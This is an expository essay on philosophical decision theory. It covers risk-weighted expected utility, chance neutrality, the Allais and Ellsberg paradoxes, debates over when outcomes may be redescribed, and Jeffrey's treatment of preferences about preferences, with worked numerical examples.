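Benjamin's argument assumes that the mother should ignore the toss once it is over and choose as if the day had just begun. Economists call this consequentialism, in Peter Hammond's sense. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's objection that it is essentially a dynamic version of the separability that people like the mother already reject. Someone who cares how the branches of a lottery fit together has no reason to ignore the others when one comes true. Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability is a similar principle, so his money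 pump for independence would work on the mother only if she accepted it.

We could also keep separability by treating "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" as different outcomes, the first of which the mother prefers. Once the coin has landed, the mother already has the outcome she wanted, and tossing again can't improve on it. Her later choice then depends only on what can still happen, provided that we count the past fair toss as part of the outcomes still ahead.

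Both accounts imply the same choice about the second toss, but they represent her concern for fairness differently. Machina includes it in the way she evaluates lotteries, without changing the outcomes. The redescription makes it part of the outcomes, so the rule for evaluating lotteries stays the same. The next two theories generalize these approaches.

### Changing the rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), keeps outcomes as they are and changes the formula. She adds a risk function r, which takes each probability to a number between 0 and 1. It starts at r(0) = 0, never falls as the probability rises, and ends at r(1) = 1. For a lottery L whose prizes are x₁, …, xₙ from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

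REU(L) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst prize, since she is sure to get at least that. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, she gives less weight to the improvements and more to the worst case.

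This can account for the person described earlier, whose two choices between a chance of $1 million and a chance of $3 million fit no utility function. Suppose she values money linearly, measured in millions, and her risk function has r(1/3) = 0.2, r(1/2) = 0.3 and r(2/3) = 0.5. The worst prize in every option is $0, except in the first, which we can treat as a chance of 1 of winning its prize.

| Option | Chance of the prize | Risk weight | Prize | Risk-weighted value |
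|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-in-two chance of $3 million | 1/2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| One-in-three chance of $3 million | 1/3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Two-in-three chance of $1 million | 2/3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

She chooses the certain million from the first pair and the $3 million ticket from the second. The prizes haven't changed, and we didn't need to add an outcome like "nothing, after turning down a million".

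But Buchak's theory doesn't cover every attitude to lotteries. Since r never goes above 1, a gamble can't be worth more than its best prize. An even chance of $100 or $99 has a value of 99 + r(1/2), which is at most 100 for even the keenest risk-taker, so the agent with the gambling bonus doesn't fit. The mother doesn't fit either. If both outcomes have the same utility, there are no improvements to weight, and the toss is worth exactly as much as giving the treat to Abigail. Buchak's agent cares about how good and bad prizes are spread across the possibilities, which is different from liking or disliking a draw. In return, she doesn't violate dominance. (Adding a bonus to Buchak's formula would bring the problem back. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker extend their result to most of the alternatives to expected utility, including one from which Buchak's formula descends.)

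The main objection is that Buchak's agent does badly by her own standards when choices come in sequence. In the pump for independence, her ticket amounts to a one-in-four chance of $3 million, which is worth 0.45 if r(1/4) = 0.15. But she will swap the gamble for a certain $1 million if the first coin lands heads, so she really has a one-in-two chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.3. She therefore pays the $100 to prevent a swap that she could have refused for free.

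*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies with a dilemma. If the agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what she ultimately wants, we can't show that her behaviour is irrational. Her wants change when the coin lands because her prospects have changed, and an adviser who counts only the money has left out some of her ends. If she instead values prospects only for the outcomes they may lead to, she can keep her preferences and stay out of trouble by choosing a good plan at the start and carrying it out, without sacrificing any of her ends.

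The second half of this reply returns to the dispute between Thornley and Gustafsson over whether earlier choices should bind later ones. If keeping to the plan serves the agent's ends as a whole, she seems to lose nothing by doing so.

If an agent's attitude to risk is one of the things she ultimately wants, it is odd to leave it out of the outcomes, which are supposed to contain everything she cares about. Stefánsson and Bradley make this point in *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2019), objecting that a separate risk function makes attitudes to risk wholly distinct from desires, even though a person who hates a risk seems to have a desire about it.

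### Wanting a chance for its own sake

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, offer a theory that treats chances as things an agent can want. They begin with a view they call Chance Neutrality, which holds that once we know whether something happened, it shouldn't matter to us how likely it was to happen.

The view is attractive in many cases. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) gives the example of finding a lottery ticket that might come from a small lottery or a large one. You should hope it comes from the small one, because you would have a better chance of winning. But once you know the ticket has won, it would be irrational to keep caring which lottery it came from.

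Stefánsson and Bradley describe two people who reasonably disagree with Chance Neutrality. Ann is a mountain climber who doesn't want to die or get hurt, but thinks a climb is worth little unless it carries some risk of both. She also avoids climbs that are too dangerous, so she prefers a range of risk in between. Bob's father plans to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't particularly want the watch, but he is outraged. When his father decides to toss a coin for it instead, Bob is satisfied. If Bob loses the toss, he has no watch, just as under the first plan, but he thinks this is a much better way not to get one.

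Stefánsson and Bradley argue that it gets the explanation backwards to say Ann really wants excitement and values the risk only as a means to it. A simulated climb might be just as exciting, but Ann wouldn't think it nearly as valuable as climbing a real mountain. Bob's case is clearer still, because having a chance of getting the watch is part of being treated equally by his father. If his father secretly used a coin with two heads, Bob might feel just as satisfied, but he wouldn't have had what he wanted. The agent with the gambling bonus, by contrast, could get the same thrill from a rigged coin as long as it believed the coin was fair.

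Stefánsson and Bradley extend Jeffrey's theory to represent such people. In their version, a possible world consists of the ordinary facts and a chance function, which assigns an objective probability to every ordinary proposition. "Bob doesn't get the watch, and had an even chance of getting it" is then a proposition that can have its own desirability.

Let L be the proposition that outcomes A₁, …, Aₙ have chances α₁, …, αₙ, so that L plays the part of a lottery. Jeffrey's averaging formula gives

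Des(L) = P(A₁ | L)·Des(A₁ and L) + … + P(Aₙ | L)·Des(Aₙ and L).

Two further assumptions turn this into expected utility. The first is the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, on which someone who knows the chance of an event should believe in it to that degree. This lets us replace each P(Aᵢ | L) with αᵢ. The second is Chance Neutrality, which lets us replace each Des(Aᵢ and L) with Des(Aᵢ). (We have to suppose that each Aᵢ settles everything else the agent cares about. Otherwise the chances might carry news, as when long odds suggest a bigger prize.) The result is

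Des(L) = α₁Des(A₁) + … + αₙDes(Aₙ),

which Stefánsson and Bradley call Linearity and regard as the centrepiece of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

They argue that rationality requires the Principal Principle but not Linearity, and so can't require Chance Neutrality. The derivation also locates their disagreement with Buchak. Anyone who rejects Linearity has to give up the Principal Principle, Chance Neutrality or the averaging formula. Buchak gives up averaging, and Stefánsson and Bradley give up Chance Neutrality. (The theorem won't move someone who already thinks that Linearity is a requirement of rationality, so the case against Chance Neutrality rests heavily on people like Ann and Bob.)

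Machina's mother now has coherent preferences. Suppose giving the treat to either child outright has a desirability of 5, and giving it to either child after a fair toss has a desirability of 6. The toss is then worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6, so she prefers it to choosing a child herself. If Abigail wins, the outcome is worth 6, and another toss would also be worth 6, so the mother has no reason to give in to Benjamin.

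*Counterfactual Desirability* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2017) similarly extends Jeffrey's theory to cover what might have happened. An agent can then find getting nothing worse if she could have had a million for certain, and still choose the option with the highest desirability.

The main objection is that this is just redescription. If an agent can care about chances in any way, the theory might fit any choice between lotteries. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that unlimited redescription would make decision theory trivial, and they criticise John Broome's proposal to save the axioms by dividing outcomes more finely. Calling one mountain "worthwhile" and another "worthless" would make Ann formally consistent with Chance Neutrality, but only by hiding the risk inside the word "worthwhile". Stefánsson and Bradley reply that their own approach is a principled version of the same strategy. They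 add only objective chances to the outcomes, do so openly and before anyone looks at the agent's choices, and drop the principle she violates instead of pretending that she satisfies it.

This answers the charge of cheating better than the charge of emptiness. Any ranking of lotteries that we can represent with numbers, however strange, fits the averaging formula if each outcome is taken together with its lottery's chances. We can give every such outcome the number of the lottery itself, and the average is then that same number. When the agent ranks only lotteries, independence, continuity and dominance no longer exclude anything.

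A further principle might restore some limits. Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, argues that when two acts have the same two possible outcomes, we should choose the one that gives the preferred outcome a higher chance, and shows that stochastic dominance follows. Whether Ann breaks this principle depends on what we count as an outcome. If the outcomes are survival and death, she breaks it whenever she passes over a safe climb for a risky one. If they include the chances, the two climbs have no outcomes in common and the principle doesn't apply to her.

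The averaging formula still constrains an agent who ranks the results of lotteries as well as the lotteries. Suppose the mother prefers a fair toss to choosing a child, but thinks that Abigail's getting the treat after a fair toss is no better than Abigail's getting it outright, and thinks the same about Benjamin. Then the value of the toss is an average of two outcomes worth 5 and can't be 6, so her preferences are incoherent. She would also have a reason to toss again every time the coin landed. To find out whether a real mother is like this, we would have to ask her whether she wants to toss the coin and also what she thinks of the result after it lands.

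## Which differences between outcomes may count?

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that have been a problem for expected utility theory ever since. In a common version, an urn holds 100 numbered balls, and each ticket pays according to which ball comes out. The agent chooses between tickets A and B, and then between tickets C and D.

| Ticket | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
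|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. A makes them rich for certain, and B would put that at risk. With C or D they will probably get nothing, so they may as well try for the bigger prize. Allais thought these were good choices. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais was making an argument about "the rational man", not a prediction about real people.

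No utility function over the amounts of money fits both choices. Let u(5), u(1) and u(0) be the utilities of five million, one million and nothing. Preferring A to B requires

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Preferring D to C requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1), which is the opposite.

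A and B pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and C and D are just A and B with that shared payment changed from a million to nothing. Savage's sure-thing principle holds that changing a payment that two options share never changes which of them is better. (Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that this isn't quite the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries and so has nothing to do with balls. Philosophers usually discuss the two together.)

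Suppose getting nothing is much worse for someone who could have had a million for certain. We can add "nothing, after refusing a sure million" as a separate outcome with a utility of −20. Plain nothing has a utility of 0, one million has 10 and five million has 12.

| Ticket | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.9 |
| C | 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 |
| D | 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 |

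She chooses A and D, and maximises expected utility both times. Without the regret, B would have an expected utility of 10.1 and she would choose it. Any utility below −10 for the regretful outcome, not just −20, would lead to the same choices.

The sure-thing principle no longer applies to her two choices, because B and D now have different outcomes on ball 11. Baccelli and Mongin quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's complaint that with this flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero". Several philosophers have therefore proposed limits on when two outcomes may count as different.

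### Differences that justify a preference

John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), discusses a man called Maurice who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle. As Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains, Maurice can defend himself by saying that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home to avoid the mountains, but not if he stayed at home to avoid Rome. Staying at home is then two outcomes, and his preferences run in a line:

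home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having refused mountaineering.

This may be a good defence, but anyone with cyclic preferences could offer a similar one. Broome therefore proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also suggests another rule, which lets a theorist divide outcomes as finely as she likes but requires the agent to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in this way. Under either rule, Maurice's defence works only if looking like a coward makes it rational to prefer one way of staying at home to another.

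Either rule stops redescription from making the axioms trivial, provided that not everything counts as a good reason. Someone who chose A over B on Tuesdays and B over A on Wednesdays would have to explain why the day of the week matters. The regret in Allais's example seems to count as a good reason, since regret is unpleasant and wanting to avoid it is hardly irrational.

But somebody has to decide which reasons are good. Many decision theorists follow David Hume, who held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to scratching one's finger. On what Broome calls moderate Humeanism, any preference is acceptable on its own, and an agent is irrational only if its preferences conflict. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If a Humean puts no limits on how outcomes can be redescribed, any set of preferences can be made coherent. If she does set limits,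 she has to say that some preferences are unjustified in themselves, which moderate Humeanism denies.

Broome thinks a difference matters if it makes one outcome better or worse in some respect, and he doesn't think preferring a thing makes it better. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), he says he prefers to brush his teeth thoroughly because he thinks it is good for them, but his dentist has been hinting that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers what is worse for him.

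If Maurice hates looking like a coward, and Broome's principle doesn't count that as a reason, then Maurice is being judged by Broome's standard rather than his own. A coherence argument wasn't meant to support that kind of criticism. The agent may not be able to use an outside standard either. According to a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bermúdez objects that we can't use facts about which outcome is really better to guide our deliberation.

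Baccelli and Mongin think Broome's principle is also ambiguous. It could count a preference as rational if it fits with whatever else the agent wants, but then almost any difference would count, and the problem of triviality returns. It could instead require those wants themselves to be defensible. A theorist studying Sen's guest and her apple would then have to ask whether politeness was called for, and perhaps what justifies politeness as a social institution, which few decision theorists want to do.

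### Differences the agent cares about

James Dreier objects in a 1996 paper that an observer could find a respectable reason for someone's choices even if that reason played no part in those choices. Perhaps Maurice never thought about looking like a coward and hadn't noticed that his preferences are circular. He would then still be incoherent, even though an observer could cite the wish not to look like a coward as a reason for his choices.

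Baccelli and Mongin take two further principles from Buchak's discussion. The first, based on Dreier's paper, is that outcomes count as different if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. The second, from a 1991 paper by Philip Pettit, is that outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Pettit thinks that we prefer things because of their properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. Going to the cinema therefore has one property he wants and another he would like to avoid. Pettit concludes that decision theory can't be independent of our everyday understanding of people, because we need that understanding to tell when two outcomes are the same.

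Pettit's principle seems to differ from Dreier's, though Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the two are separate, since the properties an agent wants are the reasons for its preferences. The mother in Machina's example is indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin. Dreier's principle, read literally, would therefore merge those outcomes, leaving nothing for a coin toss to decide. Pettit's principle keeps them separate because she cares about both children's pleasure, and each outcome pleases a different child.

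Neither principle needs a standard of value other than the agent's own. Under either one, any pattern of choice can be coherent if the agent cares about the right differences between outcomes. But the principles limit what a theorist may say about a particular agent, so the axioms can still test that agent's preferences. For example, if Maurice doesn't mind looking like a coward, staying at home is the same outcome whichever alternative he turns down, and his preferences are cyclic.

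To apply the test, we have to find out what he minds. Dreier suggests asking him to imagine a choice between mountaineering and staying at home *having refused Rome*. If he would rather stay at home, his original preferences make sense. Mamou objects that this question can give the wrong answer, and invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She likes skiing more than staying at home, and likes Rome more than skiing. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Her preferences also run in a line:

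Rome, having refused mountaineering ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome, having refused home.

Mauricette would answer Dreier's question by saying she prefers mountaineering, so she would fail his test, although nothing is wrong with her preferences. Dreier could widen the test to cover every outcome that might depend on what else was available, but Mamou thinks this would ask too much of people, especially when they have many options. It seems simpler to ask Mauricette why she chose as she did and then check the outcomes she mentions.

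Even that may not work for the Allais choices. Baccelli and Mongin think it would be fruitless to ask someone whether winning nothing on ball 11 is a different outcome for her with ticket B than with ticket D, because the theorist draws that distinction and she may not even understand it. She could tell us that she avoided B because she would have regretted it. But expected regret might affect her choice in several ways, some of which don't involve dividing the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin still think Dreier's principle is the best of the three, and would use Broome's as a stand-in when we can't ask the agent but the reason is obvious.

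Mamou's own answer to Broome is that decision theory doesn't have to choose the list. Whoever describes a decision problem implies that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can offer a list of three outcomes or four, but he can't claim that both are complete. Under the theory, he is incoherent given the three-item list but not given the four-item list. Mamou would leave the choice between the lists to a separate theory of representation.

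In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, people usually prefer the certain one. When the first programme is described as one where 400 people will die, and the second as having a one-in-three chance that nobody will die, people usually prefer the gamble. The numbers of survivors are the same in both versions. Mamou points out that calling these people inconsistent requires assuming that they care only about deaths and survivors.

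This answers the charge that the axioms themselves are empty, since a moderate Humean can say that they apply only once the list is complete. But it gives her no way to know when the list is complete, and Mamou admits that someone might still argue against Hume before that point.

### Does regret really explain the choices?

Baccelli and Mongin raise a different objection, which none of these principles addresses. They think people who redescribe the Allais choices stop too early. If regret matters when ball 11 is drawn with ticket B, we should look for it in every other outcome too.

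Someone who holds ticket D also gets nothing on ball 11, when ticket C would have paid a million. If that loss also has a utility of −20, D is worth only 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and she should choose C. Someone who holds ticket A might regret missing the five million when one of balls 1 to 10 comes out. If that regret lowers the utility of her million by more than 1 in those cases, A is worth less than 9.9 and she should choose B.

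Decision theorists have developed formal theories of regret, most of which compare the tickets one ball at a time. On any given ball, the comparison between A and B involves either the same amounts as the comparison between C and D, or no difference at all. These theories therefore give the same answer for both pairs, so they can't explain why anyone would choose A and D. (An exception is a theory by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, which can explain the pattern if each ticket has its own separate draw.)

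Our added outcome avoids the problem because it involves refusing a *sure* million, which ticket C doesn't offer. But then how bad it is to get nothing on ball 11 depends on what the other ticket would have paid on balls that nobody drew. The sure-thing principle was meant to exclude this sort of influence.

Disappointment has the same effect. A regretful person compares her ticket with the one she refused, while a disappointed person compares what she got with what her own ticket might have paid. B pays $1.39 million on average and D pays $500,000. Suppose she minds only if she falls more than a million short of her ticket's average, and that minding takes 20 from her utility. Then only the loss with ticket B hurts, and we get the same four expected utilities as before. (Baccelli and Mongin's own example judges each ticket by its worst result. That seems to favour C over D, since getting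 nothing is less disappointing when the average was lower, but averaging avoids the difficulty.)

They conclude that a developed theory of these feelings can keep the sure-thing principle or explain the Allais choices, but not both. This is true if the principle applies to amounts of money. If it applies to outcomes that include the feelings, the theory can do both, though the principle plays no part in explaining the choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers to keep the expected utility rule and put constraints on the utility function, and notes that Richard Pettigrew has restated Buchak's theory in this way. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) called such an approach to regret "utterly unpractical" in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, and Schwarz accepts that they may be right for some applications.

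Redescription works better on a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Ellsberg would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. Ellsberg chose this way because he preferred to bet when he knew the odds.

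Baccelli and Mongin separate uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball is drawn. Each bet then has a chance of winning that may depend on the urn's contents.

| Bet | Two black | One of each | Two yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Some theories apply a curved function to each of these chances before averaging them. Suppose the agent gives the three columns probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the function is the square root. Betting on red is then worth 0.58 and betting on black 0.49, while "black or yellow" is worth 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80, which matches Ellsberg's preferences. The sure-thing principle still applies within each part of the uncertainty, and the prizes are still $100 and nothing. Baccelli and Mongin think this approach succeeds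 because it revises the description of the whole problem, and even the theory it is meant to protect, instead of adding labels to a few outcomes.

### Choices that nobody could face

Adding an outcome also creates a technical problem, because Savage's agent has to rank every possible act, which here means every way of filling in a row of the table of tickets. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption, because any outcome can go in any cell.

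With three groups of balls and four outcomes (five million, one million, nothing, and nothing after refusing a sure million), there are 4³ = 64 rows. Of these, 37 include the regretful outcome at least once. One of them is a constant act that gives the regretful outcome whichever ball is drawn, and the agent has to compare it with the constant act that gives plain nothing. No menu could include both, because she gets the regretful outcome only if somebody offered her a sure million, and plain nothing only if nobody did. In effect, the theorem requires her to evaluate a certain loss accompanied by regret for refusing a million that nobody offered her.

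Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has the same problem. The figure of −20 implies that she is indifferent between plain nothing for certain and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of a million and a 1/3 chance of the regretful outcome, since 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0. Nobody could offer her that choice either. From the choices she *can* face, we can infer only that the number is below −10, given the other three utilities.

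*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) proves a theorem that requires only two constant acts. This helps a little if we want utilities only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, because the theorist no longer needs a constant act for the regretful outcome. But it doesn't settle how to treat the other impossible rows.

Broome calls a preference practical if the agent could face a choice between the two options. Maurice has three practical preferences once we divide staying at home into two outcomes, staying home having refused Rome and staying home having refused mountaineering. Transitivity then requires him to prefer the first of these to mountaineering, but he could never face that choice. So the axiom restricts only preferences he can't act on. Broome therefore concludes that a Humean has to accept that rationality doesn't constrain practical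 preferences at all.

Maurice may not have preferences about impossible choices. Economists often define preferring A to B as being disposed to choose A if offered both, and *Ethics out of Economics* adopts this definition with some repairs. The definition doesn't determine a preference when nobody could offer both. But people seem to have such preferences in a more ordinary sense. Someone who ends up with nothing can be glad that she didn't turn down a million first. If we allow attitudes like this, Maurice's preferences could still turn out to be intransitive, because he might tell us that he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, whatever his reason for staying. That would conflict with the excuse he gave for his other choices.

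Jeffrey's theory avoids most of the difficulty. "She regrets refusing a sure million, and nobody offered her one" is a contradiction, and Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank contradictions. (Broome himself used this theory to re-examine a theorem of Harsanyi's, having noted that the existing proofs with subjective probabilities all relied on versions of expected utility theory descended from Savage's.)

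Mamou applies Jeffrey's averaging formula to Maurice's case. Suppose staying at home has a desirability of 10 if Maurice doesn't look like a coward and 2 if he does, while Rome has 8 and mountaineering 6. If he thinks both outcomes of staying at home are equally likely, staying is worth 6. When someone offers him Rome, he is sure he won't look like a coward if he stays, so staying is worth 10 and he stays. When someone offers him mountaineering, he is sure he will look like a coward if he stays, so staying is worth 2 and he goes mountaineering.

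In Jeffrey's theory, dividing a proposition more finely never changes its desirability, which is always the weighted average of the desirabilities of its parts. Mamou argues that the theorist's choice of outcomes still matters, because we have to know whether Maurice was thinking of "staying at home" or "staying at home and looking like a coward" when he answered. In this theory, Maurice can use as much detail as he likes without ranking impossible combinations, but the theory doesn't determine which details he may care about.

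### Too little detail and too much

A theorist could try to avoid impossible combinations by keeping the outcomes simple. Savage expected people to do this in practice, and called such simplified models small worlds. He also saw that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. She can bet on the weather to win vouchers that she can spend tomorrow at an umbrella stall. Each voucher is worth twice as much to her if it rains, so she is indifferent between a bet that pays one voucher if it rains and a bet that pays two if it doesn't.

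A theorist who lists only numbers of vouchers as outcomes will find nothing wrong with her preferences. She always prefers more vouchers to fewer, and always prefers to bet on rain when the prizes are equal. If a voucher has the same utility in any weather, her indifference between the two bets implies that

P(rain) × 1 = P(no rain) × 2,

so the theorist works out that she thinks the probability of rain is 2/3. If we instead distinguish a voucher on a wet day (utility 2) from a voucher on a dry day (utility 1), the same indifference gives ½ × 2 = ½ × 2, and the probability is 1/2, which is what she really thinks. Her preferences and beliefs are the same in both models.

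So an agent can be coherent in a simple model that misrepresents her beliefs, and checking the axioms won't reveal the mistake. But the more detailed model brings back the previous problem, because Savage's method would require her to rank an act that gives her "a voucher on a wet day" when the day is dry. A better list of outcomes might describe what the vouchers do for her, such as keeping her dry on the way home, but to write it, we would need to know why she wants them.

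### One problem at a time

No human could include every detail anyway. Savage wrote that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess by his principles, even after reducing the problem as far as we reasonably can. Brian Kim quotes this remark in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* and argues that we should change what coherence demands.

Kim starts with evidence that people often form their preferences while deciding. In one study, students compared a job that paid $31,500 with 15 days of vacation and a job that paid $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher-paying job. The researchers also asked how much a job with 5 days of vacation would have to pay to be as good as the job with 15 days. Most students gave a figure above $36,500, which implies they preferred the job with more vacation.

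Kim argues that these students didn't need one set of preferences that worked for every decision. Having one would require a view about every possible state of the world and every possible result of their actions, described in full. No one can even think about such things, and a demand that no human can attempt doesn't apply to humans. Kim compares the demand to asking people to rank dog whistles, which they can't hear, by how startling they would be to a dog, and insisting that the ranking be transitive.

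Kim proposes requiring coherence first within a single problem, and only for the considerations that the agent has decided to take into account. Kim proposes this limit because requiring only that people consider everything relevant doesn't help much. A decision about how to spend the weekend could affect your family, your work and everyone you meet, and each effect could have further effects.

The agent's goal determines what those considerations are. Kim gives the example of a runner who hasn't trained properly, and whose goal is to finish a marathon unless it would do her lasting damage. Given this goal, two things matter: whether she finishes, and whether she ends up healthy, in temporary pain or permanently injured. Together they give six outcomes, and the goal ranks some of them. Finishing in temporary pain is better than stopping while healthy, which is better than finishing with a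 permanent injury. It would be irrational for her to keep this goal but prefer stopping to finishing with a mild ache. The limit on outcomes therefore comes from the goal the agent has adopted, so Kim doesn't need Broome's outside standard of goodness.

Kim also questions Broome's assumption that a theorist can always make incoherent preferences coherent by dividing the options more finely. If the new options really are more detailed versions of the old ones, the preferences between them should match the preferences between the old ones. Someone with cyclic preferences among the original options would then have to give up some of those preferences, however finely we divided the options. This seems right if the person really had cyclic preferences. Maurice's defence is that he never did, because "home" meant one thing when he was refusing Rome and another when he was refusing the mountains.

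A goal can be too narrow, of course. Kim imagines Steve, who has to choose between two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which comes with a guaranteed flogging. If his only goal is to make money, he can coherently be indifferent. Kim accepts this, but says that Steve can also ask which goal to adopt, and that he has no good reason to ignore the flogging. He is rational at one level and irrational at the next. (If he always had to ask a further question, he would never finish. Kim suggests that some goals can stop the regress by justifying themselves, as when someone who wants to be a good son would also choose that goal at every higher level.)

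The students with the job offers might have had different goals in the two tasks, perhaps saving money in one and travelling in the other. Each answer could then be coherent on its own. Kim thinks they are still irrational at a third level, because they have no consistent strategy for choosing goals when they evaluate job offers. Kim also notes that these preference reversals disappear when experimenters put people through a money pump, and suggests that the prospect of losing money forces them to consider their decisions as a set.

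Coherence within a single problem may also require almost nothing. Someone choosing between tickets A and B has only one preference to state, so it has nothing to conflict with. She could adopt the goal of not losing a fortune that was already hers and take A, then adopt the goal of winning as much as possible and take D in the other choice. Her choices violate independence and the sure-thing principle only when considered together, so in Allais's examples any requirement of coherence must come mostly from Kim's higher levels. Kim isn't sure that people always have to be coherent at those levels, and suspects that it depends on how the problems are related. The two Allais choices are about as closely related as two problems can be, and a person considering both can easily ask whether she wants to use the same goal for each.

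## Can preferences about preferences be placed among the outcomes?

A person who asks which goal to adopt when choosing between Allais's tickets is close to asking which preferences to have. Her answer would be a meta-preference, and the objection to coherence is that a framework excludes these. Whether the objection is right depends on what meta-preferences are about and how much of an agent's ranking each outcome has to describe.

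### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made preferences about preferences a prominent subject in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He describes an addict who craves a drug and wishes that the craving didn't move him to take it. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on, and he included animals and very young children. He also describes a doctor who treats addicts and would like to crave the drug himself, to understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. The example shows that wanting to want something is different from wanting it.

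In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen complained that economists give each person one ranking and expect it to describe her interests, her choices and her view of what ought to happen. He suggested ranking the rankings. Three outcomes a, b and c have six strict rankings, from a ≻ b ≻ c to c ≻ b ≻ a. A person might act on one of these while thinking another would serve her interests better and a third would be morally better than both. Sen thought a morality could order the rankings from better to worse, instead of only picking out the best one.

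Jeffrey took a different approach in "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974). "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is a proposition, just as "I smoke" is. Both can belong to the same algebra of propositions, so he didn't need a separate ranking of rankings.

### The smoker's two attitudes

Jeffrey's example is a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining, but would prefer to prefer abstaining. Suppose he is 90 percent sure that he will prefer smoking after dinner tonight and, whichever preference he has, 90 percent sure that he will act on it. We can then make up a desirability for each of the four combinations of preference and action.

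| | He smokes | He abstains |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking | Probability 0.81, desirability 6 | Probability 0.09, desirability 1 |
| He prefers abstaining | Probability 0.01, desirability 2 | Probability 0.09, desirability 9 |

Jeffrey's averaging formula gives the desirability of each column and each row:

Des(he smokes) = (0.81 × 6 + 0.01 × 2) / 0.82 ≈ 5.95

Des(he abstains) = (0.09 × 1 + 0.09 × 9) / 0.18 = 5

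Des(he prefers smoking) = (0.81 × 6 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.90 = 5.5

Des(he prefers abstaining) = (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 9) / 0.10 = 8.3

A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer being someone who would rather abstain. In a table of outcomes, the first preference compares the columns (smoking or abstaining) and the second compares the rows (preferring to smoke or preferring to abstain). A single set of numbers yields both preferences, so they don't conflict. He would contradict himself only if he ranked the same two propositions in opposite ways.

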